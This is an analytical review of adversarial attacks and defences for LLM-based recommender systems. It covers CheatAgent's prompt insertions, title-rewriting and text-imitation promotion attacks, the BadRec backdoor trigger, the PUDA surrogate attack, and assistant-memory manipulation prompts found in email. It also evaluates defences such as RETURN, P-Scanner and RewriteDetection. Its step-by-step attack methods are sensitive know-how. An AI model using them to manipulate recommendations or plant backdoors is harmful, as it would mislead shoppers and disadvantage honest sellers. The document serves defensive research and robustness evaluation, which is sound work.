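CheatAgent is the only attack in the table that changes the template, and other researchers have criticised it for this. Yang and colleagues, who developed DrunkAgent, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can easily alter the template and the user's history. Zhao and colleagues go further, arguing that studies that rely on direct access to the template are "fundamentally ill-posed" because platforms keep both their models and their templates secret.

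Secrecy is a fairly weak obstacle to reading a template, and PUDA itself assumes that an outsider can reconstruct one well enough to be useful. Writing to the template, however, requires access to the platform's own software. Someone with that access could simply tell the model what to recommend, and would have little reason to search for a few harmless-looking words that confuse it. This half of CheatAgent is therefore not a convincing account of how an outsider would attack a shop.

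Inserting items into a user's history is more plausible than changing the prompt template, because an attacker with a stolen password could do it by clicking on a few products. The attacker would still lack the output probabilities that CheatAgent uses to choose the items, and would have to break into one account at a time.

Even so, "ill-posed" seems too strong. CheatAgent tests a clear question about robustness: how much worse can the recommendations get when only a few words or items in the prompt change? A platform has good reason to ask this even if no attacker can reach the template, because its own engineers edit templates and users' histories contain accidental clicks and gifts for other people. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of trustworthy recommendation, treat this sensitivity to individual tokens as a problem of noise as well as of security. Ordinary noise is random, though,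 while CheatAgent searches for the most harmful change, so its results are closer to a worst case than to what users would normally experience.

Studies with a powerful attacker are also useful for testing defences. If a defence holds against someone who can see the probabilities and edit any part of the prompt, it should hold against someone who can do less with the same methods. But a successful attack by the powerful attacker doesn't show that a seller could do the same. Treating one failed method as proof of safety is also risky. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the methods that needed full access failed, but some that needed only the system's answers kept working, and an attacker with full access could have used those too.

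PUDA's own assumptions are not entirely realistic either. To build its surrogate, the attacker takes histories they have observed, swaps or deletes some items, and asks the target system for recommendations based on the altered histories. Live platforms usually don't let anyone submit a history directly, so the attacker would have to create an account for each one and click through the items. Adding fake users equal to 2% of the real ones would take many more accounts. Even under these assumptions, PUDA increased the exposure of unpopular items but got them into the top ten of fewer than 1 in 1,000 users.

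### Which positions are cheap?

Sellers are in the easiest position to change item text, because platforms expect them to write titles and descriptions, and many provide software for updating them in bulk. Yang and colleagues point out in the DrunkAgent study that rewriting a description is more direct and costs less than hiring people to post fake reviews. Wang and colleagues add that a seller can rewrite the whole text, whereas attackers in language-processing research usually alter only a few characters. The main obstacles are the platform's content checks and the need to keep the description attractive to customers.

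Publishing a web page is also cheap, but the page has no effect unless the assistant finds and selects it. The same is true of product text when the assistant searches a large catalogue. Yin and colleagues criticise earlier studies for giving the altered document directly to the model, which skips the search and selection.

Companies are already trying to influence what assistants remember, even though each memory belongs to one user's assistant. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to make an assistant remember a business favorably. The companies usually hid these prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking one opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in. Free software adds the buttons to a website, so the method costs almost nothing. This is unusually good evidence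 that people want to manipulate recommendations in this way, but weaker evidence that they succeed, because Microsoft counted attempts and says that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

Fake accounts cost more, but they can still be worthwhile for a little-known product or where a few accounts can influence an item's memory. To supply false prices or stock levels through a tool, an attacker would need to control a data source that the platform trusts. The studies in the table don't test this.

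Taking over a customer's account takes a lot of effort for what the attacker gains, because it changes only one person's recommendations. An insider who edits the template or the training data could affect every user at once, but few people have that access, and the platform knows who they are.

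## How much damage do a few inserted words or items do?

Three well-chosen insertions can make an LLM-based recommender lose about 70% of its correct recommendations, while three random ones usually do little harm. The main evidence comes from CheatAgent, an attack that Ning and colleagues tested on two small, old systems, P5 and TALLRec. They gave the attacker information that an outsider would lack.

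### How CheatAgent chooses its insertions

CheatAgent starts by looking for the places where the prediction is most sensitive. It blanks out one token of the prompt at a time and measures how much the target's loss rises:

Iᵢ = L(X₋ᵢ, Y) − L(X, Y).

X is the original prompt, X₋ᵢ is the same prompt with token i blanked out, and Y is the item the user actually chose next. L is the recommendation loss, which is high when the model gives Y a low probability. Suppose Y is a single token with a probability of 0.5, so the loss is 0.69. If blanking out *Titanic* lowers the probability to 0.45, the loss becomes 0.80 and the importance of *Titanic* is 0.11. If blanking out *Alien* lowers it to 0.2, the loss becomes 1.61 and the importance of *Alien* is 0.92, so the attacker would insert something next to *Alien*.

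Ning and colleagues found it better to blank out two neighbouring items in a user's history and insert between them. They suspect this is because the order of a user's choices carries a lot of information.

A second language model proposes what to insert. Ning and colleagues used T5, an open Google model that is also the basis of P5. They put a prefix in front of T5's instructions, a short series of vectors that influences its proposals much as extra words would. CheatAgent leaves T5 itself alone and tunes only this prefix. For each chosen position in a P5 prompt, it works as follows:

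1. It creates ten random prefixes, has T5 propose ten insertions with each, and tries all of them on the target. It keeps the prefix that led to the most damaging insertion.
2. T5 makes new proposals with that prefix. CheatAgent counts a proposal as good if it does at least as much damage as the best one so far, and as bad otherwise. It then adjusts the prefix to make good proposals more likely and bad ones less likely, for up to five rounds.
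3. It inserts the most damaging proposal, with a very small bonus for keeping the prompt's meaning similar.

The attacker does all the tuning inside their own copy of T5, so they need only the target's output probabilities. Attacking each prompt takes about 490 queries and 4.5 seconds.

### The results

On MovieLens-1M, the share of users for whom P5 put the right film in its top five (HR@5) fell from 0.2116 to 0.0614 under attack. Ning and colleagues call the relative loss, here 71%, the attack success rate. HR@5 fell from 0.0404 to 0.0119 (70%) on LastFM, a music dataset, and from 0.1420 to 0.0985 (31%) on data from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The losses in HR@10, which counts the top ten, were somewhat smaller, at 63%, 58% and 28% respectively, because some of the displaced items dropped only a few places.

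The attack also lowered the accuracy of TALLRec, which Ning and colleagues tested on film histories from 1,000 randomly chosen users. They chart the result as an attack success rate, defined here as the relative loss of AUC. This is hard to compare with the P5 figures. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so a fall from 70% to 50% would make the predictions useless but count as a success rate of only 29%.

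### What the controls isolate

Ning and colleagues also ran simpler attacks and partial versions of CheatAgent, all limited to three insertions. The table gives the relative loss of HR@5 for P5, where a negative number means accuracy rose.

| Change to the prompt | MovieLens-1M | LastFM | Taobao |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random words in random places | 8% | −2% | 2% |
| Random items in random places | 3% | 2% | 12% |
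| A hand-written negation | 6% | 16% | 4% |
| Random insertions in the places CheatAgent picks | 18% | 27% | 11% |
| CheatAgent's insertions in random places | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| Genetic algorithm, adding text at the end | 61% | 39% | 9% |
| CheatAgent without tuning | 60% | 66% | 28% |
| CheatAgent | 71% | 70% | 31% |

The random insertions test whether P5 is fragile to any disturbance. Ning and colleagues conclude from them that existing systems are "highly vulnerable", which seems too strong for losses of 2% to 12% and one small gain. These results suggest that P5 withstands most accidental noise fairly well, and that the large losses come from searching for the worst change.

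The damage depends on both which items are inserted and where. On MovieLens-1M, inserting random items in well-chosen places reduced performance by 18%, and inserting well-chosen items in random places reduced it by 37%, while the full attack, which chooses both, reduced it by 71%. On Taobao, choosing only the items or only the places reduced performance by just 11%, no more than inserting random items in random places, while choosing both reduced it by 31%.

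In the negation test, the question is which item is *not* the top recommendation. A model that processed the negation correctly should almost never answer with the right item, so accuracy should collapse, but it fell by only 6% on MovieLens-1M. The attack probably failed because P5 has learned to respond to a familiar pattern of words and item numbers, and its output seems to depend little on what the sentence means. The small drop is therefore not reassuring.

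Comparing CheatAgent with a genetic algorithm shows how much of the damage a search can do without a language model. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate texts, combines and alters the best of them, and repeats. On MovieLens-1M it came within ten percentage points of CheatAgent, using 550 queries per prompt to CheatAgent's 490. On Taobao it did far worse. The comparison is imperfect because the genetic algorithm always adds its text at the end, while CheatAgent chooses its positions.

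Tuning the prefix added about 2 to 11 percentage points. Much of that came from picking a good prefix at the start. On Taobao, the later rounds of feedback did not change HR@5.

### How much weight the figures can bear

CheatAgent uses the item the user actually chose next both to find sensitive places and to compare insertions. An outsider would have to guess that item, or could use the system's current top recommendation instead and try to displace it. But on MovieLens-1M the right film isn't in the top five for 79% of users, so this outsider would mostly be replacing one wrong recommendation with another. How much of the 71% such an attack would achieve is unknown.

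The attacker also sees output probabilities and tailors the insertions to each user. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are "slightly strong", and say the attacker could be the system's own operator, testing it before launch. An operator can reasonably use the right answer in such a test, because it can hold back each user's last purchase and treat that as the answer.

Using T5 as the attacking model may also have helped, because it belongs to the same family as P5 and might be unusually good at proposing text that confuses it. Ning and colleagues did not try an attacking model from another family against P5.

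It is also unclear why the attack worked so much less well on Taobao. One possible reason is that P5's correct predictions there tend to start higher in the top ten, so they have further to fall before they leave it. Without an attack, 83% of the correct Taobao items in the top ten are in the top five, compared with 69% for MovieLens-1M.

The results also depend on how P5 numbers the items. The figures above are for sequential numbering, in which items that users choose one after another tend to get neighbouring numbers. With random numbering, CheatAgent reduced P5's HR@5 by 58% on MovieLens-1M, 35% on Taobao and only 21% on LastFM. The LastFM figure means very little because, judging by the published fractions, P5 was right for just 14 of the roughly 1,090 people in the test before the attack and 11 after it. Inserting random items also did more harm under random numbering, reducing HR@5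 by 18% to 19% on MovieLens-1M and Taobao.

*Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) reran CheatAgent on P5 but allowed it only to insert items into the history, because attackers normally can't access the template. With sequential numbering, the losses were 69% on MovieLens-1M, 66% on LastFM and 39% on Taobao. Access to the template therefore seems to add little. On Taobao the restricted attack did more damage than the original, which is possible because CheatAgent picks insertion positions by a rule of thumb rather than testing every combination.

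The same study suggests that a seller could get items into people's histories without stealing passwords, by listing products with enticing pictures and titles that people click on without really wanting the products. This is plausible, but such a seller can't choose a different set of three items for each person and check the effect on the probabilities, so the random-item control is probably a better guide to ordinary clickbait than the full attack.

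### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of CheatAgent on a model from 2025 or 2026. The 2025 rerun used P5 and TALLRec again. Zhao and colleagues' PUDA attack targets a newer model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, but it is a promotion attack, and they did not compare it with CheatAgent.

Recent studies show that newer systems react to harmless changes in the prompt. In *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, to pick a user's next item from 20 candidates. They wrote four templates that contained the same information in different words, and accuracy varied noticeably between them. A model trained with one template was always less accurate when tested with another. Like the negation test on P5, this suggests that training on a fixed template makes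 a model depend on its exact wording.

A prompt has to list the candidates in some order, even though they have no natural one, and that order also affects the recommendations. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) calls LLMs "extremely sensitive" to it, and *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) treats the same effect as a reliability problem.

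Small changes in a user's history can affect how the system explains its recommendations, even when the recommended items stay the same. *RobustExplain* (2026) tests LLM-written explanations after realistic changes to the history, such as accidental clicks. Consistency scores averaged around 0.50, which the paper describes as only moderate robustness.

None of these studies searches for the three most damaging insertions, so they can't show whether a newer model would lose 70%, 30% or 5% of its accuracy. They do make it unlikely that the problem has disappeared with larger models. A changed recommendation is a fault only if it fits the person less well, because a good recommender should respond to its user's history. If someone's last three purchases are baby clothes, for example, the recommendations ought to change.

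### Finding and removing inserted items

The 2025 study by Ning, Fan and Li is mainly about a defence called RETURN, which uses other people's histories to spot items that don't belong. It counts how often each pair of items occurs in the same history, with separate counts for items next to each other, two places apart and so on. For item i in a user's history, it then calculates

Aᵢ = Σⱼ C(i, j) / C(i, all),

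where the sum runs over the other items in the history. C(i, j) is the number of times i and j occur at that distance from each other, and C(i, all) is the total for i and any item at that distance.

In the study's example, a customer's history is a skirt, ties and heels, in that order. If the skirt has 100 recorded partners two places away and 30 of them are the heels, but nobody else has chosen the ties near either product, the skirt scores 0 + 30/100 = 0.3 and the ties score 0. RETURN deletes items that score 0. It replaces other low-scoring items with ones that fit the rest of the history, because deleting too much would leave the recommender with little information.

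The number of items an attacker has inserted is unknown, so RETURN makes ten cleaned versions of the history, treating a slightly different number of items as suspicious each time. The recommender runs on all ten versions, and a vote over its outputs decides the final list. The table shows HR@5 for P5 with sequential numbering.

| Dataset | No attack | Attack | Attack, with RETURN | No attack, with RETURN |
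| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.2116 | 0.0646 | 0.1384 | 0.1675 |
| LastFM | 0.0404 | 0.0138 | 0.0266 | 0.0376 |
| Taobao | 0.1420 | 0.0863 | 0.1124 | 0.1006 |

RETURN recovered about half of the lost accuracy on each dataset and raised TALLRec's AUC under attack. Simpler defences were less reliable. Deleting the three items that a language model rated least likely worked nearly as well on MovieLens-1M, with an HR@5 of 0.1303, but recovered much less on Taobao. Deleting three items at random gave 0.0969 on MovieLens-1M, perhaps because CheatAgent's insertions work in combination, so removing one weakens the rest. Adding an instruction to watch out for noise in the history did not help (0.0624), which fits with how little the word "not" affected P5.

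The RETURN defence harms recommendations for unattacked users more than the study's wording suggests. Ning, Fan and Li write that it "can almost maintain" normal performance, but on MovieLens-1M HR@5 drops from 0.2116 to 0.1675, a loss of 21%. The defence raises HR@5 by 0.0738 for attacked users and lowers it by 0.0441 for the others. Applying it to everyone would therefore improve the average only if more than 0.0441 / (0.0441 + 0.0738) ≈ 37% of users had been attacked. On LastFM the threshold is about 18%. A platform would do better to clean only the histories it suspects.

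The Taobao figure for users without an attack looks like a mistake. It is 0.1006, lower than the 0.1124 for attacked users with the same defence, and all four accuracy figures in that row match those for a version of RETURN that makes a single cleaned history for *attacked* users.

RETURN also needs plenty of data. On LastFM, it still worked when random items were added to the histories it learns from. Deleting 15% of the items from those histories reduced HR@5 under attack from 0.0266 to 0.0165, the same score as with randomly generated counts. The published results for deleting 30% are identical to those for 15%, so this finding needs checking. The defence takes 0.86 seconds per recommendation, about three times as long as the fastest alternatives.

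More seriously, Ning and colleagues did not test RETURN against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could choose items that often appear alongside the user's real purchases but still mislead the model. They could also corrupt RETURN's counts, which came from the recommender's training data, by creating fake accounts that buy both skirts and ties so that the ties look normal. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues call for defences that keep adapting as attacks change, and RETURN's counts don't do that by themselves.

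### Replacing the template's words

Zheng and colleagues' system, LRPRec, replaces the template's fixed instructions with 38 vectors that it learns during training. The vectors start as the model's representations of a handwritten template. Training penalises each one by max(0, ‖p − a‖ − 0.5), where p is the learned vector, a is its starting point and ‖p − a‖ is the distance between them. A vector can therefore move up to 0.5 without penalty. Beyond that the penalty grows, because the LLM may be unable to interpret vectors too far from real words. LRPRec also summarises each user's history as a vector and adds it to all 38.

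With 20 candidates to choose from, LRPRec picked the right item 49.5% of the time on MovieLens, compared with 44.6% for the best handwritten template for that dataset. The corresponding figures were 54.1% and 50.3% on Steam (a dataset of video games), and 50.2% and 45.9% on LastFM. LRPRec's accuracy also depended much less on the template it started from.

Almost all of the gain in accuracy comes from the user's own vector. Without it, the learned instructions beat the best handwritten template by less than half a percentage point on every dataset. LRPRec calculates that vector from the user's history, so an item inserted into the history would influence the model twice, once in the list of past items and again through the instructions. An attacker would, however, have no instruction words to change. LRPRec may therefore be better protected against a reworded template but just as vulnerable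 to inserted items, or even more so. Zheng and colleagues did not test inserted items.

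## Can a seller promote an item by changing its text?

A seller can get some LLM-based recommenders to show a product to five or six times as many people by changing three or four words in its title. But most products start with very little exposure, and the same kind of change did almost nothing in later tests on other systems.

### A few words in a title

Zhang and colleagues tested title changes on Amazon data for sports products, beauty products and toys. They randomly chose 10% of the items in each category as targets and changed only their titles, without altering the trained recommender. They attacked P5, TALLRec, CoLLM and RecFormer. CoLLM works like TALLRec but also puts vectors learned from past ratings into the prompt. RecFormer reads each item's text as a sentence and a user's history as a series of such sentences. Only RecFormer could rank the whole catalogue, so its results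 are the easiest to interpret.

The simplest attack puts a few words of praise, such as "great" or "perfect", at the end of the title. Another asks GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from before 2024, to make the title more attractive. The other four attacks come from research on fooling text classifiers, and they query the recommender as they go. TextFooler, for example, works as follows:

1. It estimates how much each word in the title affects the item's exposure.
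2. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 words with similar meanings.
3. It discards any that don't fit the grammar or that would change the title's meaning too much, according to an automatic measure.
4. It keeps the replacement that raises exposure most and moves on to the next word, stopping if exposure has risen by five percentage points.

BertAttack also swaps words, but it chooses replacements that a language model predicts for that position. DeepWordBug introduces typos, and PuncAttack inserts punctuation. The table gives the exposure rate on RecFormer, based on each user's top 50 recommendations.

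| Change to the title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.00282 | 0.00458 | 0.00439 |
| Praise words | 0.00242 | 0.00389 | 0.00439 |
| GPT-3.5 rewrite | 0.00293 | 0.00583 | 0.00547 |
| PuncAttack | 0.01138 | 0.01654 | 0.01241 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.01488 | 0.02134 | 0.01595 |
| BertAttack | 0.01371 | 0.02705 | 0.01384 |
| TextFooler | 0.01547 | 0.02844 | 0.02232 |

On sports products, TextFooler raised the average target item's exposure from about 282 users in 100,000 to about 1,547 by changing only 3.4 words per title. Overall accuracy, measured by NDCG@10, was 0.0078 both before and after the attack, but a score that low had little room to fall.

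Promoting some products this way reduces the exposure of other sellers' products. Each user's list has 50 places and the sports catalogue has 18,357 products, so the average exposure is always 50/18,357 ≈ 0.0027, even if every seller uses TextFooler. The targets started at about this level and ended at nearly six times it.

Praise words lowered exposure or left it unchanged, probably because a word like "great" doesn't help RecFormer predict which customers the item suits. This may not hold for every system, since the same words raised P5's scores for toys by 3.3%. The GPT-3.5 rewrites raised exposure slightly in the table, where RecFormer had no extra training on the Amazon categories. After such training, the rewrites made almost no difference for sports products and lowered exposure in the other two categories. TextFooler still raised exposure for sports products, from 0.0026 to 0.0107.

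Zhang and colleagues call the changes subtle, based on automatic measures of similarity and fluency, but their own examples are less convincing. A toy called "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park" appeared in 1.1% of users' lists under its real title. Misspelling "People" as "ePople" raised this to 7.0%, as did changing "Little People" to "Little Inhabitants". Shoppers might overlook the typo, but a parent looking for Little People toys would probably notice the wrong name.

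For the other three systems, the study reports the average predicted probability that a user wants the item. TextFooler raised it on every dataset, by between 14% and 205%. For sports products on TALLRec, the probability rose from 0.040 to 0.109. A change in predicted probability is weaker evidence than a change in exposure rate. TALLRec was also barely better than guessing on this data, with an AUC of 58%.

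A title that promotes an item on one recommender may not work on another. CoLLM and TALLRec both use the LLaMA language model, so titles tuned against either one also did better than the originals on the other. But titles tuned against RecFormer, which uses a different model, did worse than the originals on both.

Already popular items gained the most exposure. With TextFooler, exposure rose by 0.016 for the 150 most popular toys and by 0.013 for the 150 least popular. Shilling usually benefits unpopular items more.

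### Titles against fake accounts

Zhang and colleagues also tried four shilling attacks on RecFormer: random, bandwagon, Aush and Leg-UP. The last two use neural networks to generate fake users, and had access to 20% of the training data. On sports products, exposure was 0.0029 with no attack, 0.0028 to 0.0030 with the shilling attacks, and 0.0107 with TextFooler. On beauty products, all four shilling attacks slightly reduced exposure.

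This makes sense because RecFormer stores no item vectors that fake ratings could shift. Fake users can affect it only by changing what it learns about text in general. Adding more accounts helped the attack slightly. With 1,000 bandwagon accounts (about 5% of the number of real users), exposure for toys rose from 0.0042 to 0.0048, while NDCG@10 fell from 0.037 to 0.034.

The comparison may be unfair to shilling, though, because the 1,000 fake accounts were spread across about 1,190 target products, a tenth of the toy catalogue. A seller with a single product could use all of them to promote it and might do much better.

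Shilling also had larger but inconsistent effects on the two LLaMA systems, so LLM-based recommenders are not immune to fake accounts. The random attack raised TALLRec's average probability for beauty products from 0.057 to 0.085, but the bandwagon attack cut it to 0.008. On CoLLM, Aush raised the average probability for toys from 0.38 to 0.50, compared with 0.58 for TextFooler.

### Correcting the titles

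One simple defence is to have an LLM proofread every title before it reaches the recommender. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to correct spelling, grammar and suspicious word substitutions. On sports products, this cut the exposure of misspelled titles from 0.0149 to 0.0035, close to the normal level. The exposure of TextFooler's titles hardly changed, falling from 0.0155 to 0.0151.

The toy example suggests why. GPT-3.5 restored "ePople" to "People", but "Inhabitants" is spelled correctly, and nothing in the title shows that it is wrong. The corrected title, "Surprising Audible Comic Park: Little Inhabitants", still reached 5.9% of users. A newer model might recognise the toy. A platform could also compare each edit with the previous title, but this wouldn't help if the seller used the altered title from the start.

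### Imitating popular products

TextFooler changes only a few words, but a seller can rewrite the whole listing. TextSimu, the attack by Wang and colleagues that uses no fake accounts, does this by making an unpopular product's text resemble that of popular ones:

1. It finds the 50 popular items whose text is most similar to the target's.
2. It extracts 20 keywords that are central to their descriptions.
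3. Five copies of an LLM, each with a different invented personality, rewrite the target's text to include the keywords and match the style of a popular item.
4. The LLM merges the five versions, and the attacker checks how often the system now recommends the item.
5. The five copies discuss the result and propose further changes until the item does well enough or they reach a limit on the number of rounds.

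Wang and colleagues attacked four recommenders that use a language model to turn item text into vectors. They put the altered text into the training data, so this is a poisoning attack, although it involves no fake purchases. The table shows the hit ratio (HR@50) of the promoted items on two of the recommenders.

| Attack | MoRec, beauty | RecFormer, beauty | MoRec, office | RecFormer, office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
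| TextFooler | 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |
| TextRecAttack | 0.0046 | 0.0294 | 0.0015 | 0.0044 |
| ATR-2FT | 0.0087 | 0.0588 | 0.0035 | 0.0076 |
| TextSimu | 0.0281 | 0.0742 | 0.0088 | 0.0125 |

TextSimu came first in all 12 combinations of recommender and dataset. Even its best result, on the beauty data, put the item in only 7.4% of users' top-50 lists. That is still roughly 14 times the rate for an average product, which would appear in about 0.5% of lists because the catalogue has 9,247 products. The attack worked best on RecFormer, which relies most on text. It doesn't seem to need a powerful LLM, since it still reached 6.4% on the same data when GPT-4o mini was replaced by Gemma, an open model with two billion parameters.

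TextFooler did far worse than in the earlier study, even on the same recommender. One reason may be that Wang and colleagues excluded the most popular tenth of items as targets, while Zhang and colleagues did not. Another may be that the recommender trained on the altered text. The method of choosing words probably also matters. Zhang and colleagues adapted TextFooler to maximise exposure, but Wang and colleagues seem to have used it largely in its original form. TextRecAttack, which appears to be the adapted method, did about 25 times better than TextFooler on RecFormer for beauty products.

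To catch such rewriting, Wang and colleagues built a detector called RewriteDetection. It cuts an item's text in two, has an LLM guess the second half several times, and calculates

S = S_A + β S_R.

S_A measures how many of the real second half's word sequences also occur in the guesses. A high value suggests that an LLM wrote the text. S_R measures how much the number of recommendations changes when a guess replaces the real second half, and β is the weight given to S_R. The detector flags the item if S is above 0.1.

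On beauty products, the detector caught 92.5% of the attacks, and 94.8% of the texts it flagged were attacks. If half of the test texts were attacks, these figures imply that it also flagged about 5% of honest texts. At those rates, a larger share of its flags would be wrong in a shop where attacks are rare. If 100 of a shop's 10,000 listings were attacks, the detector would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 500 honest listings, so about five out of six flagged listings would be honest. Honest sellers also use LLMs to write descriptions, which could lead to even more false flags.

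### Claims that work on shoppers

A system that reads a description and replies in words may respond to its persuasive claims. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) edited product descriptions to include sentences that exploit cognitive biases, the mental shortcuts that sway human buyers. Wang and colleagues' survey of trustworthy recommendation quotes one of these sentences: "This is the most popular choice among customers!"

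Claims of this sort, known as social proof, consistently made LLMs of different sizes recommend the product more often and rank it higher. Appeals to scarcity and exclusivity had the opposite effect, which surprised Filandrianos and colleagues because shops often use them. A seller therefore can't assume that tactics that work on people will also work on LLMs.

The success of social proof doesn't necessarily contradict the failure of praise words on RecFormer, because the systems and the content are different. "Great" is an opinion that any seller could add, while "most popular" is a factual claim that would be worth knowing if it were true, though the LLM can't check it from the description alone.

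More recent models are still vulnerable. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that appeals to authority, popularity claims and marketing phrases significantly affected LLMs' reliability as shopping assistants. In a separate task of reviewing academic papers, signs of a prestigious affiliation reduced accuracy by up to 32.5%, with the largest drop for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

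### Pictures as well as words

Many recommenders also use product photos, which might make them harder to fool because an honest photo could contradict a misleading title. *C3H* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that changes both the photo and the title. The seller does not query the recommender or add any new words.

The main target was VIP5, a version of P5 that also reads images. It compresses each item's picture into a few vectors before comparing items, so some details get lost. Guan and colleagues reasoned that the details that matter most should be those that survive compression and appear in both text and picture. For each phrase f in the listing, they calculate

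κ(f) = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − V) and χ(f) = A_text × A_vis.

C is how central the phrase is to the text. V is how much attention CLIP, a public model that matches images with words, gives to the corresponding part of the photo. If C = 0.2 and V = 0.7, then κ = 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76, so a phrase can score well by standing out in either the text or the photo. A_text is 1 for a phrase in the title and lower elsewhere, and A_vis is how well the phrase matches the whole photo. χ is the product of A_text and A_vis, so a phrase scores well on it only if both are high.

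The program ranks the phrases on each score, combines the rankings and picks the top two. It moves their words to the front of the text and deletes filler and negative words. It then chooses among the original photo, three crops and a version with adjusted contrast and brightness.

On MicroLens, a dataset of short videos, the share of users with the target item in their top 20 rose from 0 to 27%. On Amazon beauty products, it rose from 0 to 2.9% or 6.2%, depending on the prompt. Three filters that look for abnormal content changed the MicroLens result by less than half a percentage point. There was little abnormal content to detect, because the edited listing contained only the seller's own words and a normal-looking photo.

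The 27% figure overstates what the method adds. It is an average over nine videos, which Guan and colleagues chose because the unattacked system did not place them prominently. Their exposure started at zero, so it could only go up. Fifteen rival attacks, including typos, fake clicks and altered pixels, raised the same videos to between 15% and 20%, and C3H reached 17% when it picked phrases at random. Nearly any disturbance seems to lift these videos off zero, and choosing the phrases carefully adds about ten percentage points. The target was also always among the candidates, whereas on a real platform it would first have to become one.

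Changing both the text and the image worked better than changing either alone. On MicroLens, 18% of users saw the targets when only the text was changed, and 16% when only the image was. The same edits worked on Qwen2-VL, an open model with two billion parameters that takes text and images as input, where 5% to 19% of users saw the targets. Guan and colleagues did not test a deployed platform.

### A trigger that any seller can use

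A seller who uses TextFooler or TextSimu has to tune the text of each product separately. With a backdoor, an attacker corrupts the training data once, and the recommender then promotes any item whose title contains the trigger.

Ning and colleagues tested their backdoor attack, BadRec, mainly on LLaRA, which combines item titles with vectors from a conventional recommender. They added the trigger to a randomly chosen candidate item and counted how often the system recommended it. A normal model did so in 0% to 7% of cases, and an attacked model in nearly all of them. A few characters, a word and a whole sentence all worked as triggers.

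These percentages are much higher than for the other attacks, but they cover only cases where the item is already on the candidate list, so they are not exposure rates. Judging by the published fractions, two of the three test sets had only about 100 cases each. The third was much larger and gave the same result.

Ning and colleagues also propose a defence, P-Scanner, which checks item titles and removes suspicious items from the candidates. The defender doesn't know the trigger in advance, so one LLM generates a wide range of triggers and a second learns to detect titles that contain them. The two models train in turns, with the first learning to produce more triggers like the ones the second missed.

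The table compares some of the defences on LastFM. The trigger is a short string of characters at the end of the title. HR@1 measures accuracy on ordinary items.

| Defence | Triggered item recommended | HR@1 without triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 0.504 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 99% | 0.521 |
| LLM rewrites every title | 4.5% | 0.301 |
| P-Scanner | 0% | 0.410 |

Rewriting every title disables the trigger, but it also damages the legitimate titles. P-Scanner does better, although it still reduces the system's accuracy by almost a fifth on LastFM and about 5% on Steam. It can scan the catalogue in advance, so it hardly slows down recommendations.

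P-Scanner looks for text that seems out of place, so a trigger that reads like ordinary advertising should be harder to find. A phrase such as "long-lasting comfort" might work, but any honest sellers who already used it would benefit from the backdoor too.

### PUDA and the trouble with relative gains

PUDA, the attack by Zhao and colleagues on systems with a secret prompt template, has four stages:

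1. **Guess the prompt.** An LLM proposes instructions that could explain users' recorded choices. The program tests the proposals on a surrogate, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats until they stop improving.
2. **Train the surrogate.** The attacker trains a small copy of the recommender on the interactions they can see and the target system's answers to altered histories.
3. **Rewrite the title.** An LLM studies the titles of popular items and of items that the surrogate often recommends, then rewrites the target's title in a similar style.
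4. **Create fake users.** Each fake history starts with a popular item. The program adds the target, other popular items or items the surrogate suggests, always choosing the one that keeps the history closest to an average real one.

The surrogate had one billion parameters, about a third as many as the recommender under attack. Zhao and colleagues promoted five of the least popular items in each dataset. The table gives hit ratios as percentages.

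| Dataset | HR@10 before | HR@10 after | HR@50 before | HR@50 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty | 0.0105% | 0.0405% | 0.0317% | 0.0927% |
| Goodreads (books) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0657% |
| Steam (video games) | 0% | 0.0105% | 0.0843% | 0.1635% |

Zhao and colleagues correctly describe the beauty result as an improvement of about 3.9 times, but only about 16 of the dataset's 40,226 users had a target in their top ten after the attack, up from about 4. The attack used around 805 fake accounts, or more than 60 for each additional user reached. On Goodreads, none of the 6,031 users had a target in their top ten before or after the attack, and only about four had one in their top 50.

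The result looks better for a seller whose product nobody sees. There are 54,542 beauty products, so an average one would appear in about 0.09% of top-50 lists. At best, PUDA raised some of the least popular products to that level, and it did about as well on Steam. Goodreads has only 4,058 books, so an average book would appear in 1.2% of lists, and the targets remained far below that.

PUDA did at least as well as the other methods in nearly every comparison, though the margin was sometimes small. On Goodreads, PuncAttack matched PUDA's HR@50 by only adding punctuation to titles. TextFooler again did poorly. Without fake users, it lowered HR@10 on beauty products from 0.0105% to 0.0079%, a difference of about one user.

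Percentage gains are especially misleading when researchers target the least popular items, as they often do. Comparing the target's exposure after the attack with an average item's exposure gives a better idea of the harm.

### Where does copywriting end?

Some of these attacks are hard to tell apart from ordinary marketing. PUDA's new title for an eyebrow pencil added that it was long-wearing and weighed 0.04 oz, as a copywriter might. The University of Illinois' *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations* is a step-by-step guide for people who want an AI assistant to shortlist their product. It suggests changes to try and explains how to measure the results. TextSimu does much the same when it rewrites a description and checks how often the system recommends the item.

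Zhang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues treat a change as acceptable if the new title stays close to the old one. This limits how noticeable the attack is but has little to do with honesty. For example, "Little Inhabitants" is close to "Little People" but gets the product's name wrong, while an honest seller who replaced a useless description with a good one would go well over the limit.

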